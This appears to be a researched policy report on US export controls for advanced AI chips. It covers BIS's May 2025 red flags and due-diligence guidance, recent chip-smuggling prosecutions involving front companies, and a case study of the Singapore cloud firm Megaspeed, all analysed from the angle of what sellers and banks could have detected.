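Ten megawatts is small for a commercial AI data center. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf that month, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus, which is 500 times as large. The threshold therefore covers sites where serious training is possible, including those of most sizable, honest cloud companies. BIS does not say what the additional scrutiny should involve, but a sensible seller would probably ask who rents the chips.

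### The customer's own customers

A chip buyer with a clean record can still rent the chips to a company in Shanghai. The last warning sign on BIS's list is that a compute provider, in any country, cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

In May 2025 such rentals were mostly legal. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud service, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 summary by the law firm Wiley. The May 2025 policy statement, which BIS called an update to its earlier opinions, restricted supplying chips for AI training only where there was "knowledge" of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A cloud company in Malaysia that hosted a Chinese shop's website would have matched the red flag without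 breaking any rule.

The documents also differ in scope. The flag mentions only users from China but covers anything they do with the chips. The statement BIS suggests compute providers sign covers all D:5 countries and Macau, but only the training of AI models. A provider that runs finished models for Chinese customers could therefore sign the statement truthfully and still fit the flag's description.

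Many providers would struggle to answer truthfully, because customers can open accounts online and resell what they rent, and the provider may have checked only a credit card. In such cases the flag mainly shows that the provider doesn't know who its customers are, so a chip seller can reasonably ask how it plans to find out.

### What BIS asks customers to sign

BIS recommends that sellers obtain an end-user certificate before they do business. The certificate should name all parties to the sale and state what the end user will do with the chips. The customer also certifies that it will not pass the chips on for restricted military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction.

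BIS suggests a longer list of questions about the customer's line of business, website and role in the sale, and about where the chips will be delivered and installed. Other questions cover whether the customer will use the chips, keep them in stock, resell them or rent them out, and who a reseller's next buyer is. BIS also suggests asking new customers for a business licence. It suggests asking the customer for the location of its ultimate parent's headquarters and the end user's, and for a promise to pass the export rules on to anyone who receives the chips from it. BIS says these suggestions are not meant to replace certificates that already work.

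A customer's signed answers are more useful for finding contradictions than for stopping someone who is willing to lie. BIS suggests looking for telephone numbers from the wrong country and businesses that do not match the goods. Refusing to sign may be a red flag, but some honest customers will also refuse, for example because a contract forbids them to name their clients. These customers can usually offer other evidence.

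### No question about money

None of the eleven red flags covers the source of the customer's money, and neither do the due diligence actions or the suggested questions. The seller learns about it only indirectly. A recent incorporation date suggests that the company has not had time to earn enough to pay for the order. Its line of business and web presence give some idea of its income, and the ownership check may reveal a wealthy parent company.

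A seller relying on these substitutes can miss a lender. Suppose an eight-year-old software company in Singapore, with a local owner and a good website, borrows $30 million from an unknown firm in Hong Kong and orders servers. The seller would learn that the company had never bought advanced chips before, but that is true of thousands of honest companies, and nothing on the list would lead the seller to the loan. A bank that asked about the source of funds would find the lender straight away.

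BIS's older red flags still apply. One of them is paying cash for an expensive item, but it would not cover a bank transfer of borrowed money. BIS calls its new list non-exhaustive, so a seller can add a question about investors and lenders. Egan and Heim had already included funding of unclear origin in their proposed profile in 2023.

### Guidance with legal consequences

The list is guidance, so a seller does not break the law merely by skipping one of the checks. It is also less formal than some of BIS's earlier red flags. In December 2024, BIS used a formal rule to add eight red flags to the guidance printed in its regulations, according to Covington (2024), another law firm. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, even this printed guidance "does not change or interpret" the export rules.

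The list matters mainly as evidence of "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability of diversion. Once BIS has publicly described a warning sign, a seller that saw it will find it hard to claim it suspected nothing. WilmerHale write that the documents "confer 'knowledge' on the exporter community", which can create a licence requirement where none applied before. That wording is strong, because some signs are weak evidence on their own. A buyer being a new company does not by itself show a high probability of diversion, since the same is true of most AI start-ups. An unexplained refusal to name the installation site is much stronger evidence.

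Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes how a seller would assess a sale of chips for AI training. The seller first asks whether the chips will train models for a customer headquartered in China or another D:5 country. If so, that is a red flag, and ignoring it could be enough for BIS to bring a case. The seller then has to ask whether, given the red flag, it has "knowledge" of a military-intelligence or weapons use. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS may treat red flags and a lack of due diligence as aggravating factors. A senior BIS official said at a conference that penalties would be larger where red flags were present or the exporter had not checked enough.

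Crowell & Moring advise sellers to resolve any red flag before going ahead. A seller that does this and records the answer has a defence if the customer turns out to have lied.

For foreign companies, the Entity List is the greater threat. In May 2025, BIS warned that it may add foreign parties to the list if they train AI models for companies from D:5 countries or Macau and the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It said this could happen "even where no violation of the EAR occurs" (the EAR are the export regulations). BIS can list a party for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, without first proving a case in court. A listed cloud company would find it very hard to replace or add chips, which may well hurt it more than a fine.

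The Entity List is also useful to BIS when it cannot easily collect a fine, for instance from a company with no property or staff in the United States. But listing a company that broke no rule punishes it for conduct it may have believed to be legal.

### Lawyers' objections and the case for the list

Arnold & Porter object that BIS uses the Entity List warning to threaten companies that lack "knowledge", or whose work for a Chinese customer has no other connection to the export rules. They see the guidance as an attempt to get more "voluntary" due diligence from companies by threatening enforcement, and conclude that companies must now follow the spirit of the rules as well as the letter.

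Another complaint is that the guidance leaves companies uncertain about how much checking is enough. Hughes Hubbard (2025) expect BIS to use the documents to support cases based on "awareness of a high probability", and point out that companies will have to make and defend "inherently subjective judgments" about their checks. BIS doesn't rank the eleven flags or say how many add up to a high probability, whereas its 2024 guidance to banks named four flags that carry special weight. This gap in the guidance is real, though law firms have some reason to stress it because they earn money by advising on such uncertainty.

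Sellers also have fewer opportunities to ask BIS what it wants. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly reports rising penalties and less government training and outreach. A large chip company can afford lawyers to advise it instead, but a small reseller may just turn away every unfamiliar customer, much as banks drop small clients who cost too much to check.

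Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers monitored themselves very carefully. On 3 December 2026, Caro recounts, Huang told a Senate committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips. That admission removes the simplest argument against the list, that there was no diversion to prevent, but it does not show that these particular warning signs are the right ones.

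The better argument for the list is that smugglers use the methods it describes. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, compared the guidance with indictments from early 2026 and found the same route in both, through intermediaries and front companies in third countries. BIS can also revise guidance much faster than a regulation, and sellers can adapt it to their own business. The alternative in May 2025 was a worldwide licensing system, which would have burdened honest buyers far more.

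Publishing the warning signs helps smugglers prepare. They can write a better website, or buy a dormant company founded in 2015 so that the date of incorporation looks harmless. Sellers would therefore do well to give most weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as a working data center or a long record of real business, and less to signs that a buyer can easily fix.

### Enforcement so far

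No BIS penalty for ignoring the May 2025 flags appears to have become public by early December 2026. Export cases are slow, and some of the exports behind BIS's early 2026 penalties dated from 2024, so the lack of a public penalty is only weak evidence that BIS does not intend to use the flags.

In the nearest case, BIS alleged that an affiliate of Teledyne, an American technology company, exported thermal cameras without a licence eight times in 2024 to an address on the Entity List. BIS had begun listing addresses without company names that June, to hinder shell companies that change their names but stay in the same place. Torres Trade Law concludes that screening has to cover addresses as well as names. But the case did not depend on an ignored red flag, because a listed address creates a licence requirement outright. Under the May 2025 list, an address that resembles a listed party's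 is only a reason to investigate.

In another 2026 case, BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, $252 million for illegal shipments worth about $126 million. The legal maximum is twice the value of the transaction. The company also agreed to several audits of its export compliance, and the employees and senior managers responsible no longer work there. At the same rate, a seller that delivered $120 million of servers to a front company could be fined $240 million, if BIS could establish a violation.

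BIS has not yet tested in a published case how much ignoring a red flag counts towards proving "knowledge". The chip-smuggling indictments don't test this either, because they allege deliberate schemes to hide where the chips were going.

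## Shell companies in US chip-smuggling prosecutions

Since August 2025, federal prosecutors have brought a series of cases against people accused of buying advanced chips through small American companies and sending them to China. At least one of the buyers was a shell company with almost no assets. The court papers show who sent these customers money, where they claimed the chips were going, and how they appeared to sellers.

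Most of this evidence consists of allegations. A criminal complaint (an investigator's sworn statement) and an indictment (a charge approved by a grand jury) contain claims that prosecutors still have to prove, whereas a guilty plea leads to a conviction without a trial. In the five cases below, Alan Hao Hsu, Hsu's company Hao Global, and a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun are the only defendants known to have pleaded guilty.

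### The companies and the charges

In October 2025, Hsu and Hao Global, based near Houston, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in transfers from China helped pay for them. KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in Texas, reported that the local US Attorney called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026.

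The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to charges against two other businessmen. Prosecutors allege that one worked with people who obtained chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else. The purchasers allegedly said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that need no licence. The other man ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect mislabelled chips and discussed giving US authorities a false account of who the customer was.

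Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 in a case involving Janford Realtor, a company that never took part in a real estate transaction. The indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), alleges that the group sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The group allegedly lied about the chips' destination and received more than $3.89 million from China. According to Fortune (2025), the defendants allegedly found buyers in China before placing orders through Janford and a second American company.

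Freifeld reported for Reuters that ALX Solutions, in El Monte, California, was founded in 2022, shortly after the first chip controls. An August 2025 complaint accuses its two operators of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China over almost three years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped* describes at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The declared recipients never paid ALX. Payments came instead from companies in Hong Kong and China, one of which sent $1 million in January 2024.

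In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026). The same prosecutors' office handled the ALX case, but it is unclear whether this defendant was involved in that case.

EarthMade Computer, also in California, looks much less like a shell. It is a "solution provider", a firm that sells and sets up computer systems. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), prosecutors accuse its owner of smuggling servers to China with false paperwork. According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), the alleged scheme took place in 2023 and 2024, and the false documents named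 end users and destinations to which the servers could legally go. Two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. The owner was indicted in September 2026 on charges of conspiracy, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

The largest case by far involves a server maker's own staff. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China (Scannell, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*). Sun, one of the three, has pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

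On 8 December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new indictment that added a fourth person, Shuwei Shao. Shao allegedly used several companies to hide that orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. One of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

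### Who could see what

The table sorts the evidence from the first four cases by who could have had it. Prosecutors did not sort it this way, so the entries for sellers and banks are judgements based on what each normally receives.

| Sign | Seller, at the time of the order | Buyer's bank | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX was less than a year old when it began buying H100s | Yes, from the company register | Age only | Yes |
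| Janford's name suggested an estate agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, and that it had never sold a property |
| Hao Global had almost no assets | Only by asking for accounts | Mostly, from its account | Yes |
| Large orders | Its own sales only | Payments, but rarely the type or number of chips | The total from all sellers |
| Money from China or Hong Kong (Janford, Hao Global, ALX) | Normally no | Yes | Yes |
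| Money from Malaysian shipping companies (EarthMade) | Normally no | Yes | Yes |
| ALX's declared recipients never paid it | No | Only if it had the export papers | Yes |
| One of ALX's declared customers was not at its address | Yes, by checking | No | Yes |
| False labels or shipping papers | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Messages about avoiding the export rules (ALX) | No | No | Yes, on seized phones |

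Most of these sales took place before BIS published its warning signs for chip buyers in May 2025. But the sellers had BIS's older guidance, which already listed goods that do not fit the buyer's business as a warning sign.

### Payments from China

The transfers from China went to the front companies, which would normally have paid their suppliers from an American account. A supplier could therefore have checked every payment it received and found none from China.

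The front company's bank could see the foreign money but had little reason to connect it to chips. Transfers from China to a Florida company called Janford Realtor might have looked like a family buying a house. A later payment to an electronics firm would have given the bank reason to ask questions, even with no reference to chips in the payment message. The Justice Department mentioned no bank report in its announcements about Janford, ALX or Hao Global, so it is unclear whether any bank noticed.

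If a seller had asked for the source of funds, Hsu would have had to explain how a company with virtually no assets could pay for millions of dollars' worth of chips. A dishonest customer can produce a false loan agreement or invent an investor, but the seller then has a name to check and a document that may later prove the customer lied.

The $176 million paid to EarthMade, a computer dealer, came from Malaysia, so a bank that looked only for payments from China would have missed it. The type of sender was a better clue. Shipping companies usually charge for moving other people's goods, so a bank might have asked why two of them were paying a computer dealer so much.

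### Ownership

All four companies would probably have passed the usual test for a link to a country of concern, which is based on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Prosecutors describe each as an American business owned by people living in the United States, and do not allege that any had a Chinese parent company. Arnold & Porter identifies Hsu as an American citizen.

The owners' nationality or place of birth would not have shown a seller who was paying for the chips or who would receive them, though it could have led the seller to flag some of the owners. Of the two people said to own and control Janford, for example, one is a Chinese national and the other is a US citizen born in Hong Kong.

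The Virginia company in Operation Gatekeeper had a parent in Beijing, which an ownership check should have found. But prosecutors accuse its chief executive of helping with inspections, storage and a cover story, so a check on the buyer of the chips might not have covered the company.

### The buyer's business

Only Janford had a name that plainly conflicted with its order. "ALX Solutions" and "Hao Global" could be names for almost any kind of business, and EarthMade did sell computers. A company can also easily remove this sign by changing its name. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that one of the defendants tried to rename Janford "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in May 2025.

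Perhaps no one who saw even Janford's odd name would have acted on it. Prosecutors allege that its supplier, the owner of an Alabama electronics company, was part of the conspiracy. A firm further up the supply chain would have seen an electronics company buying electronics. The Super Micro case raises the same problem on a larger scale, because Liaw sat on the board of the company whose servers were allegedly diverted. A red flag does little good if the person who sees it wants the sale to go through, so a seller needs someone outside the sales team to review large orders.

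### Order size

Most of these orders involved little computing power. An A100 performs at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, Janford's 400 chips would have performed about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, or 0.4 per cent of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

The Justice Department gave the value of Hao Global's chips, $160 million, but not their number. At $50,000 each, the price the Chinese appliance company paid for H100s in servers, that would buy 3,200 chips. In 90 days, these could perform about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. A check designed to find developers of the largest models would not have flagged either company.

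Order size is a more useful indicator when a seller compares it with what it knows about the buyer. ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024, and named customers in Singapore and Japan. One invoice from 2023, for a customer in Singapore, came to $28.4 million, according to Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports*. That was a very large purchase for ALX, which was founded in 2022. A US export control officer later found that the Singapore customer did not exist at the address given.

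Of the four cases, this one shows most clearly what an independent seller could have caught. The seller could see the buyer's age and the size of the order, which together gave it a reason to check the Singapore customer before delivery. The visit to the address exposed the problem.

Checking whether an order fits the buyer is less useful when the buyer is an established dealer. In one alleged transaction, EarthMade's owner ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. That order is plausible for a company that supplies computer systems, and it is only about a fortieth of the $300 million in the indictment. The seller therefore also has to find out who will buy the servers from the dealer.

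### Declared end users

All these schemes allegedly depended on false statements about who would use the chips or where they would go. Sellers could check some of these statements more easily than others. If a buyer says the chips are for an American customer, the seller may never ask about exports, because a domestic sale normally needs no licence. A foreign customer draws more attention, but the seller may have to send someone abroad to confirm that it exists.

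ALX's shipments went to freight companies, a warning sign on BIS's 2025 list. But ALX arranged those exports after buying the chips, so its supplier may not have seen the shipping papers.

The new Super Micro indictment also casts doubt on inspections, which are among the strongest checks available. AFP reports that the defendants allegedly used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had left for China. Inspectors are harder to deceive this way if they confirm that the machines run and compare their serial numbers with the seller's records, instead of only counting them.

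### The schemes nobody caught

These cases include only people whom investigators found, so they cannot show how many smugglers a given indicator would miss. Three of the first four companies received money from China or Hong Kong, but the share among all front companies may be different. Transfers from China leave bank records that investigators can obtain, so companies that take such payments may be easier to catch and prosecute.

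An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose half of 100 front companies receive money directly from China, and the other half are paid through other countries. Investigators catch ten companies in the first group but only one in the second. Ten of the 11 prosecuted companies would then have direct payments from China on record. A check for such payments would appear to find 91 per cent of front companies, but it would really find only half.

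The cases are also skewed toward buyers in the United States, where American prosecutors can most easily arrest people. All four buyers were there. A front company in Malaysia that orders from a Malaysian distributor may break the same rules without anyone involved coming within reach of an American court.

The amount of smuggling outside these cases is uncertain but probably large. PC Gamer cites a report that $1 billion of Nvidia's chips reached China illegally in the three months after the controls tightened in 2025. That rate would amount to $4 billion a year, whereas the five cases together involve roughly $3 billion over several years. The US Attorney in the Janford case said it would be naive to treat that scheme as an isolated incident.

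Journalists have also found routes that appear to differ from the prosecuted ones. CBS News found that some of the Chinese-owned American companies that obtained Nvidia's chips had leased or resold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Some of that trade may be legal. An ownership check would flag these companies but would probably have cleared Janford and Hao Global, while a check for payments from China might do the reverse.

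BIS could get a better estimate by inspecting a large random sample of buyers that no check had flagged. If one in 200 of these buyers were a front company, BIS would have to inspect about 600 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

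## Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation

Megaspeed International buys Nvidia's chips and rents out their computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. Its recorded orders are far larger than those of the small American companies in the smuggling cases, and it had data center contracts and a large, well-known customer. The United States and Singapore are investigating it, but neither appears to have charged it as of early December 2026. Business filings and internal contract records document much of what it did. The claim that its chips reached China is still an allegation. The only official decision against it is the US blacklisting of November 2026.

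### From 7Road to Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report based on the company's filings. A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) to the US Commerce Secretary, which relies on a New York Times investigation, calls Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

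Megaspeed's current owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company set up in October 2023. Tan Yong Peng became a director of Swiftdata at the end of that month and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. Alice Huang (Huang Le in Chinese) stepped down as Megaspeed's managing director at about the same time, after eight months in the role, according to media reports. The only officers listed in either company's filings are Tan and a company secretary, both Singapore citizens.

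The filings don't reliably show who ran Megaspeed after that. Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025, almost two years later, and the US government refers to Huang as the company's chief executive in June 2025. Cotton's letter names the chief executive as James Tan, presumably the same person as Tan Yong Peng. It says Tan lived in Shanghai and most of the other executives were also based in China.

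### Ninety times the assets in one year

In 2023 Megaspeed had assets of $33 million, no revenue and a loss of $21,283. In 2024 it had assets of $3 billion, revenue of $294 million and a loss of $20 million. Its cash flow statement shows $10 million from financing in 2023 and only $844,555 spent on investing activities in 2024. The $10 million could not have paid for $3 billion of assets, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere. There may be an ordinary explanation, since servers bought on credit don't appear in a cash flow statement until the company pays for them.

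Reuters later reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth a total of $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) notes that the total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it overstates what Megaspeed spent or earned. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment, or whether Megaspeed obtained any US licences it needed.

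The table shows the largest orders for Nvidia hardware, with the price per unit worked out from the totals.

| Equipment | Units | Price | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 2,362 | $578 million | $245,000 |
| H100 servers | 1,088 | $265 million | $244,000 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | $547 million | $243,000 |
| H200 servers | 818 | $199 million | $243,000 |
| GB300 modules, July 2025 | 249 | $804 million | $3.2 million |

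Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed these orders with Aivres Systems, a server maker in California. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. Aivres had the best view of Megaspeed's orders, but another seller might have wanted to investigate Aivres itself because of these ties.

The prices Megaspeed paid would not have raised suspicion. If each server held eight chips, it paid about $30,000 per chip, whereas the Chinese appliance company that ordered through a Malaysian broker paid $50,000. The number of chips is more striking, because the four server orders come to about 52,000. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips could in about 56 days perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

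### Alibaba's deposits

Much of the recorded business was with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that the Chinese technology group Alibaba set up in 2023. Under an agreement of 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment and intellectual property to Apex as security for its obligations. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) cites corporate records of the pledge, which was still active in November 2026.

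Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits by Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. Four months later Speedmatrix ordered GB300 modules from Aivres for $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with the components it ordered for them. Apex's systems may have been a different model, but the company apparently deposited roughly their full price before it could use them.

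Some of the quantities also match. One agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, exactly the number of H200 servers in one of the Aivres orders. Another, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 GB300 modules, about right for a rack of 72 GB300 chips. It would be odd if both matches were coincidences, though they don't prove that Speedmatrix bought the machines for Apex.

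The short-seller Culper Research had alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to gain from a fall in Nvidia's share price, so it had an incentive to present the facts as unfavourably as possible. The internal records support the claim that Apex's money helped pay for the hardware. However, AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) notes that the records do not show any hardware reaching China or disclose who used the computing power.

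### Two years of investigation

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. The public learned this only on 16 November 2026, from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

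Also in June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers did an end-use check, a visit to find out whether a buyer has the goods and is using them as it declared. They interviewed Alice Huang during the visit. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments have not disclosed what the agents found, and their statement refers only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

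The $804 million order for GB300 modules is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. It is unclear whether Aivres delivered them. The order still shows why a chip maker has to tell the server makers it supplies which buyers it has refused, since the server makers deal with the buyer.

Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary in October 2025. Citing the newspaper investigation, he described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore and said US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. He also said Megaspeed's purchases made up nearly 2 per cent of the worldwide data center sales of a US company (evidently Nvidia) in the previous year.

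Singapore's police confirmed that month they were investigating Megaspeed over "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". The reference to domestic laws matters because Singapore doesn't enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally. It does act against fraud and dishonesty, so a company that lied to a supplier in Singapore about where chips were going could face charges there even if the export broke only American rules. In November 2026 the police said the investigation was continuing.

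The US inquiry has also extended to a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not a relative. This is relevant to customer checks only because it raises the question of whether Nvidia vetted Megaspeed independently. Reuters could not verify reports that Alice Huang had links to the Chinese government, and China denies them. Singapore's home affairs ministry said the authorities there had not investigated Alice Huang over such links.

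On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex, to the Entity List. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes BIS's reason as a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. BIS did not find that any diversion had taken place.

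If the allegation in the Super Micro case about hidden orders for Megaspeed is true, some suppliers may not have known that Megaspeed was their customer. The company is not a defendant in that case.

### The companies' replies

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports the company's claim of cooperation. This is consistent with the US government's statements, but a company can cooperate with an inspection and still fail it. In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance with the export rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

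Nvidia says it is cooperating with congressional investigations and has responded to the US government's request for documents about Megaspeed. It says its policy is to comply with the export rules and strictly follow the government's lists of sanctioned parties and prohibited users. Following the lists alone would not have stopped sales to Megaspeed before November 2026, but Nvidia had stopped 17 months earlier, after investigators asked for its records. Nvidia also says it is completing its due diligence on Aivres and does not plan to sell to the company.

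Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will contest the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

### The three indicators, year by year

The table covers what an outsider could have learned from filings and published reports. The internal contract records became public only in December 2026, so no seller could have used them when the orders came in.

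| Year | Link to a country of concern | Money | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Former name 7Road; a new owner registered in Singapore | No revenue; $10 million from financing | Assets of $33 million |
| 2024 | Two Singaporean officers; from June, a pledge to an Alibaba company | The same pledge, which identifies a likely backer | Assets of $3 billion by the end of the year |
| 2025 | Press reports of executives based in China | A loss of $20 million in 2024 on revenue of $294 million | Nearly 2 per cent of a chip maker's data center sales, according to Cotton's letter |
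| 2026 | Entity List in November | Culper's report in May; Apex's deposits in December | $13.3 billion of recorded agreements |

The clearest warning sign before the large purchases was Megaspeed's small size relative to its orders. The larger H100 order alone cost more than 17 times the company's total assets in 2023. A seller could have asked how a company with no revenue would pay for it without knowing anything about China. This comparison only works for the early orders, because once the 2024 accounts were available, Megaspeed looked like an established company with $3 billion in assets, and another $500 million order would have seemed proportionate.

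Honest cloud companies can grow almost as suddenly as Megaspeed did. A start-up that signs a long contract with a large customer can borrow against that contract, buy thousands of chips and report its first revenue a few months later. Its accounts would look much like Megaspeed's. A seller that refused all buyers with this profile would turn away many new compute providers, so when an order is large it has to check the buyer's customer contract and lender.

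Megaspeed matched some of the warning signs BIS issued in May 2025 but not others. Its orders had increased enormously, and reporters who visited its Singapore office in October 2025 found no signs of activity. But it had a website and could document space for its servers. The 52,000 chips in the server orders would need about 73 megawatts, and in May 2025 Megaspeed recorded a seven-year, $897 million agreement for 96 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia. Checking for sufficient electricity can expose a shell company, but it would have made Megaspeed look more credible, although BIS also calls for additional scrutiny of sites that large.

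#### What an ownership check would have shown

A basic ownership check in early 2024 would have led from Megaspeed to Swiftdata, a Singapore company with a Singaporean director. A seller that only asked where the parent company was registered would have had no reason to stop the sale. Name screening wouldn't have helped either, because none of the companies in the chain was on the Entity List until November 2026.

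A more careful seller would have noticed that Swiftdata was a few months old and asked who owned it, who funded it and why Megaspeed had come under a new parent company just before it began buying chips on a large scale. Megaspeed's former name would have been another lead, since a search for 7Road points to China. Neither fact shows who controlled Megaspeed, because companies often restructure before they raise money and a spin-off can become independent of its former parent.

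The seller should also have asked to speak to the people running the business. If the US government's description is right, Alice Huang was still chief executive 19 months after stepping down as managing director, so a seller that screened only the officers in the filings would have missed the person in charge. Comparing the names in the filings with those on emails and contracts takes almost no effort.

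#### What a source-of-funds check would have added

A seller that asked Speedmatrix in the second half of 2024 how it would pay could have learned of Apex from the pledge in Malaysia's corporate records. A second search would have shown that Apex's registered address is in a Singapore building leased by Alibaba, one of the largest technology groups in China, and its shopping subsidiary Lazada.

The same check would probably have had a different result at Hao Global, the Texas shell company in the smuggling cases, which would have had to invent an explanation for its money. Megaspeed could have given the true and plausible explanation that a large customer had paid in advance. By a bank's standards, funding from a well-known company under a written contract has a clear origin. The check would have cleared Megaspeed on the second indicator but flagged it on the first, because its purchases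 depended on Chinese money.

A compute provider or chip seller checking the source of funds should therefore find out what the payer gets in return, even if the payer is reputable. A customer whose deposit covers the full price of the machines, and who has a claim on them if the operator defaults, is somewhere between a tenant and an owner. The arrangement may be innocent, since customers who pay billions in advance reasonably want security, but it would justify asking Apex what would happen to the servers if it enforced its claim.

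### Why a Chinese customer proved little

At the time of these orders, the law broadly allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries. BIS did not restrict large rentals of this kind until November 2026. A seller who learned in 2024 that Alibaba was Megaspeed's main customer would have had reason to ask further questions. But many Southeast Asian data centers shared this business model, and most companies with the same link were probably doing nothing illegal.

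Whether the chip sales were lawful depended on the kind of link Megaspeed had to China. If Megaspeed was an independent Singapore company that rented computing time to Alibaba, its customer's nationality did not normally make the sales unlawful. But if Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, the chips needed a licence even if they never left Malaysia. This licence requirement was less clear until BIS issued guidance in May 2026, which addressed what NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) calls a "year-old potential loophole" for Chinese companies outside China.

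Other possibilities would have been more serious. Megaspeed might have acquired the chips on behalf of a Chinese company, a practice that rules introduced in 2023 were meant to curb, or sent the hardware to China. Its customers might have used the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence. Someone reading a public filing could not tell any of these from ordinary renting.

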